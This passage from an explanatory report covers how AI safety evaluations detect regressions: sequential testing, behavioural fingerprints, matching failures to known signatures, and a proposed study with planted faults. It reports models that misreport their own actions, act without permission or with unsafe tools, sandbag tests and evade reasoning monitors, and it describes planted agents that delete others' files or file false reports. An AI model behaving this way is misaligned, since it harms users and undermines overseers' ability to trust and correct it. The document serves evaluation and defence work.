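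Evaluators could use fewer runs by predicting which items have got worse and rerunning only those. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as how confident the new model is in its answer and how differently the two versions rate the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons of the two versions more often helped with harder mathematics and programming. No single sign worked best for every update. Many of the signs also require access to the model's internal calculations, which a company has for its own models but outside testers usually do not.

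### Stopping a test early

A team does not have to fix the number of runs in advance. *AgentAssay*, a testing system released in March, adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each run, the system updates a total that measures how much better the results fit one failure rate than another.

Suppose a long history shows that the old rate was 1%, and the team wants to detect a rise to 2%. Each failure adds ln(2% ÷ 1%), or 0.693, to the total, because failures are twice as likely at the higher rate. Each pass subtracts ln(99% ÷ 98%), or about 0.010. For a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the team concludes that the rate has risen if the total reaches 3.47, concludes that it has not if the total falls to −1.58, and continues testing while the total is between those limits.

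On average, this takes about 470 runs if the rate is still 1% and 630 if it has doubled, compared with 980 for a test of fixed length. A new version that never fails would pass after 157 runs. An unlucky sequence of results can take much longer, so a team with a fixed budget may run out of runs before the test reaches either limit.

*AgentAssay* has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. If an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs, the observed rate is 90%, but the confidence interval extends below 85%. At the same pass rate, 100 runs would also be inconclusive, and 200 would be just enough for a pass. By default, an inconclusive result goes to a person for review.

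In the system's own experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed test. But the agents passed every run, so the total always moved in the same direction and reached the limit at the same point. The experiments therefore show how quickly the test clears an agent that never fails, but not how well it detects one that has got worse.

### Comparing behaviour instead of results

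*AgentAssay* can also look for changes in how an agent works. It reduces each transcript to a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing, for example, how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. Hotelling's *T*² test then compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs, accounting for how the 14 numbers vary together.

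Fingerprints are useful for safety evaluations because they use more information from each run than a pass/fail verdict does. If a new version of an agent stops checking who owns a file before deleting it, its pattern of tool use may change in every run, even if the deletion causes harm in only a few. A team could notice this change long before it had seen enough failures to compare rates.

The reported results do not establish that fingerprints can detect a change in the failure rate. According to the paper, fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes, while tests based on pass rates had none. But pass rates stayed at 100%, so there was no change in them to detect. Nobody had deliberately made an agent worse, and the paper describes experiments with planted regressions as still in preparation. The 86% measures how often the method reported a difference in behaviour, whether or not the difference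 mattered. For example, a new version that writes shorter answers would have a different fingerprint without being less safe.

The paper also reports that the full system reduced the cost of testing by 100% by analysing stored transcripts instead of running the agent. This can work for questions about a version that has already run, such as whether it ever broke a rule, but it cannot detect a regression in a new version, which has no transcripts.

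The system also reuses old results in a riskier way, called a warm start. It begins the sequential test with a total based on earlier runs, so the test needs fewer new ones. The error rates hold only if those earlier runs came from the same version, or from one whose pass rate differs by no more than *δ* ÷ 2. After a model update, the team does not know whether this is true, because it is still trying to measure the difference. If the old version was safe and the new one is not, the warm start makes the test more likely to pass the new version.

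## When a rerun can be skipped

Software teams can match failure signatures instead of rerunning a failed test because they rerun it only to find out whether the failure was real. In a safety evaluation, a rerun also produces data about the model, so whether the team can skip it depends on why they needed it.

### Replacing a run or estimating a rate

When the harness has spoiled a run, matching the failure to a known signature saves the team the work of investigating it, but they still have to rerun the item to get a result.

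The matched signature should come from the error that ended the run, because an agent can recover from other errors and complete the task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, about 40% of runs contained an error in the environment. On one of those two and one other, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. A team that replaced every run whose transcript contained a known error could therefore replace nearly all of them.

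A team may instead rerun an item to estimate its failure rate. A signature match can identify the kind of failure but not how often it occurs, so the team still needs the reruns. One failure in five runs is compatible with any rate from 0.5% to 72%, while ten in 50 would narrow the range to between 10% and 34%. The number of runs needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

The team also should not limit extra runs to items that have failed. An item with a 20% failure rate passes its first five runs about a third of the time, and it would then get no extra runs.

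Evaluators have good reason to look for runs they can skip, because repeated runs are expensive. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

### The cost of a missed fault

A diagnostic rerun is one whose only purpose is to show whether a failure was real. A team could use the following rule to decide whether to skip it:

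skip the rerun only if *q* × *L* < *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the rerun would reveal a real fault, *L* is the loss from missing that fault, and *c* is the cost of the rerun. The proposed rule applies ordinary expected-cost reasoning, and no published study appears to have tested it on safety evaluations.

If a rerun costs $5 and a missed fault would cost $100,000, the team should skip the rerun only if *q* is below 5 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. Matching at SAP was much less accurate than that. At the loosest setting, about 4% of the dismissed failures had failed every rerun, and perhaps half of those were real, which would put *q* at about 2%. At that rate, skipping a $5 rerun makes sense only if a missed fault would cost less than $250.

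The table applies the rule to published costs, again with a loss of $100,000. The InfraBench figures come from Gao and colleagues, who estimated the cost of 36 attempts for each combination of model and harness. The other figures come from Hugging Face. In MLE-Bench, agents enter machine-learning competitions, and in PaperBench they try to reproduce research papers.

| Evaluation | Approximate cost per run | Highest *q* that allows a skip |
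|---|---|---|
| InfraBench, cheapest combination | $0.02 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average | $1.84 | 1 in 54,000 |
| InfraBench, most expensive combination | $5.39 | 1 in 18,600 |
| MLE-Bench with o1-preview | $73 | 1 in 1,400 |
| PaperBench with o1, including grading | $466 | 1 in 215 |

These benchmarks measure ability, but a safety evaluation of agents also costs money for tokens, machines and grading. The error rate at SAP would be more than four times too high even for PaperBench.

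A team could not realistically show that its matcher meets the limit of 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, the team would need about 60,000 checks without finding a real fault. At $5 each, those checks would cost $300,000, which is three times the loss the team is trying to avoid.

The evidence would have to come from how the failure arose. If the harness's record shows that the provider rejected the first request, the model had no opportunity to misbehave. *q* is then practically zero, and a diagnostic rerun would waste money.

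The rule can also favour skipping a rerun when the failure is certainly real. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, a rerun has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing it again. Multiplying that chance by a loss of $100,000 gives $1, less than the rerun's $5 cost. The team is right to skip this rerun, because it would almost certainly pass and provide very little information. But the failure still happened, so it should stay in the count. SAP's rule treats skipping a rerun and dismissing a failure as one decision, but a safety team needs to make them separately.

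### Whether a later test would catch the mistake

The size of *L* depends on what happens after a false dismissal. SAP runs further tests on the combined code every day and another round of automated and manual tests before a release. An and colleagues suggest that a team with such safeguards can accept a looser threshold.

The effect can be large. Suppose a fault costs $100,000 if it reaches customers, but later tests catch 99% of dismissed faults, at a cost of $100 each in extra work. The expected loss from a dismissal falls to

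0.01 × $100,000 + 0.99 × $100 = $1,099

and a team could skip a $5 rerun if *q* were below about 1 in 220.

AI companies also test in stages. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, regression tests based on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing, and monitoring of everything the model writes and does, including its reasoning. The monitoring might reveal a fault the evaluation missed, but only once the model was in use. Matching would therefore be easier to justify for versions still in training, which the company will test again, than for the last evaluation before anyone uses the model.

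OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much can depend on these results. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

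In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

Matching could easily have hidden these regressions. The predecessor presumably showed some of the same behaviour less often, so a store built from its runs might already have contained the signatures. Nobody has reported that OpenAI uses such a store. A company that used one could dismiss failures that should stop a release, and $100,000 would probably be far too low an estimate of the loss.

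A false alarm could also be expensive if it led a company to hold back a sound model. This makes checking more valuable, since a few dollars spent rerunning a test or reading a transcript might prevent either mistake.

### Reading the failures

The cost rule also applies to reading a transcript, with *c* as the reader's time. For model failures, reading the transcript will often be a better check than a rerun, because the reader examines the run that failed.

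OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, reports that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant in a test of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to its grader, but the others appeared to be a real regression on some requests for help with illicit activities. If the company had assumed that the grader's mistakes explained the whole drop, it would have missed the regression. In another test, which combined images with text about self-harm, staff examined the failures by hand, found false alarms from the grader and concluded that the model met the requirements for launch.

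An April 2026 addition to the report describes two drops that looked similar but seem to have had different causes. OpenAI was testing whether a second model could detect certain behaviour by reading GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning. In the tests where one of the drops occurred, the second model often reported that GPT-5.2 had used a hint, and the reasoning frequently showed that it had. The grader counted these reports as mistakes because it judged that the hint had not affected the final answer. Much of that drop may therefore reflect how the test defined a correct report.

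The other group tested sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, and its missed cases appeared to be genuine. A team that had learned from the first group to treat a falling score as a labelling problem would have misread the second.

### Checking a random sample of matches

A team that dismisses matched failures should keep checking some of them. If it dismisses 1,000 and a program picks 60 at random to check, the checks cost $300 at $5 each, compared with $5,000 for checking all 1,000.

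If none of the 60 sampled failures is a real fault, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the matched failures are real, which still allows for nearly 50 of the 1,000. If one of the 60 is real, the upper limit rises to about 8%. A sample of this size can expose a bad matcher, but it cannot show that a matcher is good enough for a decision where the potential loss is large.

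These limits assume that each check detects a real fault when there is one. If reruns reveal only half of the real faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 10% after 60 clean reruns. For model failures, people should therefore read a sample of transcripts instead. They should not know that the program has matched the transcripts, because they might look for reasons to agree.

A purely random sample can also miss an entire signature. A signature that accounts for 20 of the 1,000 matches has about a 29% chance of not appearing among the 60. Checking a few matches for every signature and choosing the rest at random would be safer. Missing a signature matters because a program that matches exact text makes the same decision about every failure with that signature. If a regression produces 20 identical failures, the program will dismiss all 20.

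### Retiring old signatures

The method tested at SAP never deletes a signature, but OpenStack's developers had a procedure for removing theirs. The elastic-recheck website greyed out any signature that had not matched a failure for ten days. A developer then looked up the bug report. If the report had been closed, whether because the bug was fixed or for another reason, the signature was a candidate for removal. If it was still open, the developer checked whether the bug still existed.

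OpenStack deleted signatures to reduce the load on the search system, though it generally kept those for permanent infrastructure problems. The deletions also removed patterns that might later have matched other failures. OpenStack advised developers to put a link to the search in the bug report so they could restore a deleted signature if the failure returned.

For a company that evaluates a new model every few months, a change to the model, harness or grader would be a better reason to suspend a signature than ten days without a match. The company would record which versions of all three each signature comes from, and suspend the signature when a relevant one changes. For example, a model update would suspend the signature for an agent that gives up on a task, but the signature for a rate-limit error could stay in use. The team would then investigate the next few matches before using a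 suspended signature again. It should keep the old counts to compare failure rates.

If signatures expire after ten days without a match, the most common ones would never expire. Only regular checks can catch a mistake in one of these, which would hide more failures than a mistake in a rare signature.

### Reporting the score both ways

In the earlier example of 40 failures in 500 runs, the failure rate is 8% with every failure counted and 2.1% (10 ÷ 470) without the 30 matched runs. The team should publish both figures, along with the number of runs removed for each signature.

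Publishing both also shows whether the matches affect the decision. The version fails either way if the company's limit is 1%, and passes either way if it is 10%. With a limit of 5%, the result depends on the 30 matches, so the team should investigate all of them, which would cost $150 at $5 each. A version that passes either way might still have regressed, so the team would also have to compare it with its predecessor.

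Others who want to exclude different runs can recalculate the score only if they have the individual results. InfraBench and Accelerate Bench, for example, disagree about excluding provider failures. Hugging Face points out that most evaluations appear as a single accuracy figure, and describes a shared format, Every Eval Ever, with programs that convert logs from several common harnesses. A safety team might have to withhold transcripts that contain dangerous instructions, but it could still publish each run's verdict and signature.

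### A study that could test the method

Researchers could find out how many real regressions matching would hide by planting some in a model, much as Alshammari and colleagues used planted faults in Java projects. The following design is a proposal.

The researchers would first run an unaltered model many times and fill the signature store from its failures. They would then lock the matcher's settings and give it failures from altered copies of the model. Whoever builds the matcher should not know what the alterations are. The table lists four kinds of alteration that the study should include.

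| Planted change | Example in the build-cache item | Why it tests the matcher |
|---|---|---|
| A known failure becomes more common | The agent deletes another team's file in 5% of runs instead of 1% | The store already contains the signature |
| A new cause produces a familiar result | The agent no longer checks who owns a file | The failure resembles an earlier false alarm |
| Unsafe behaviour damages the environment | The agent disables the machine's network connection | The harness records an ordinary connection error |
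| A new kind of failure appears | The agent files a false report about what it deleted | The store should contain nothing similar |

The study would also need runs in which the researchers deliberately cause harness failures, for example by cutting connections or stopping containers. These would show how much work matching saves. A copy with a harmless change, such as a tendency to write shorter answers, would show how often a new style alone prevents a match.

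The researchers could plant a regression by training the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Adding a hidden instruction to randomly selected runs would take less work, and they would know which runs they had altered. However, a model following an instruction may leave different traces from one whose training has changed.

When a regression is trained into a model, nobody can tell which failures it caused, because the original model would have produced some of them anyway. The researchers would therefore count how many model failures the matcher dismisses and test whether the rise in failures is still detectable afterwards. Suppose the original model fails 10 times in 1,000 runs and the altered copy fails 50 times, which is overwhelming evidence of a regression. If the matcher dismisses 90% of each model's failures, one failure remains for the original and five for the copy. Six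 failures would split at least this unevenly by chance about 22% of the time, so the team would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

The number of different regressions matters more than the number of failures from each. Running 20 altered copies 500 times each would cost about $18,400 at the leaderboard's average price, plus training and baseline runs. Even if the matcher hid none of the 20 regressions, it could still hide up to 14% of similar ones. More runs of the same 20 copies would barely lower that figure, because most would test the same signatures again.

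The researchers should compare matching with a simpler rule that excludes only runs that stopped before the model received the task. This rule needs no signature store and cannot exclude anything the model did. If matching saves little more work than this rule, there is no reason to accept its additional risk.

Before paying for any of this, a company could replay its old records, as An and colleagues did. For example, OpenAI could fill a store with failures from GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor and check whether the two regressions still showed up after matching. This would require no new runs of either model. But a company can replay only the regressions it has noticed, and those may be easier to detect than the ones it missed. Planted regressions avoid that problem because the researchers know about them from the start.
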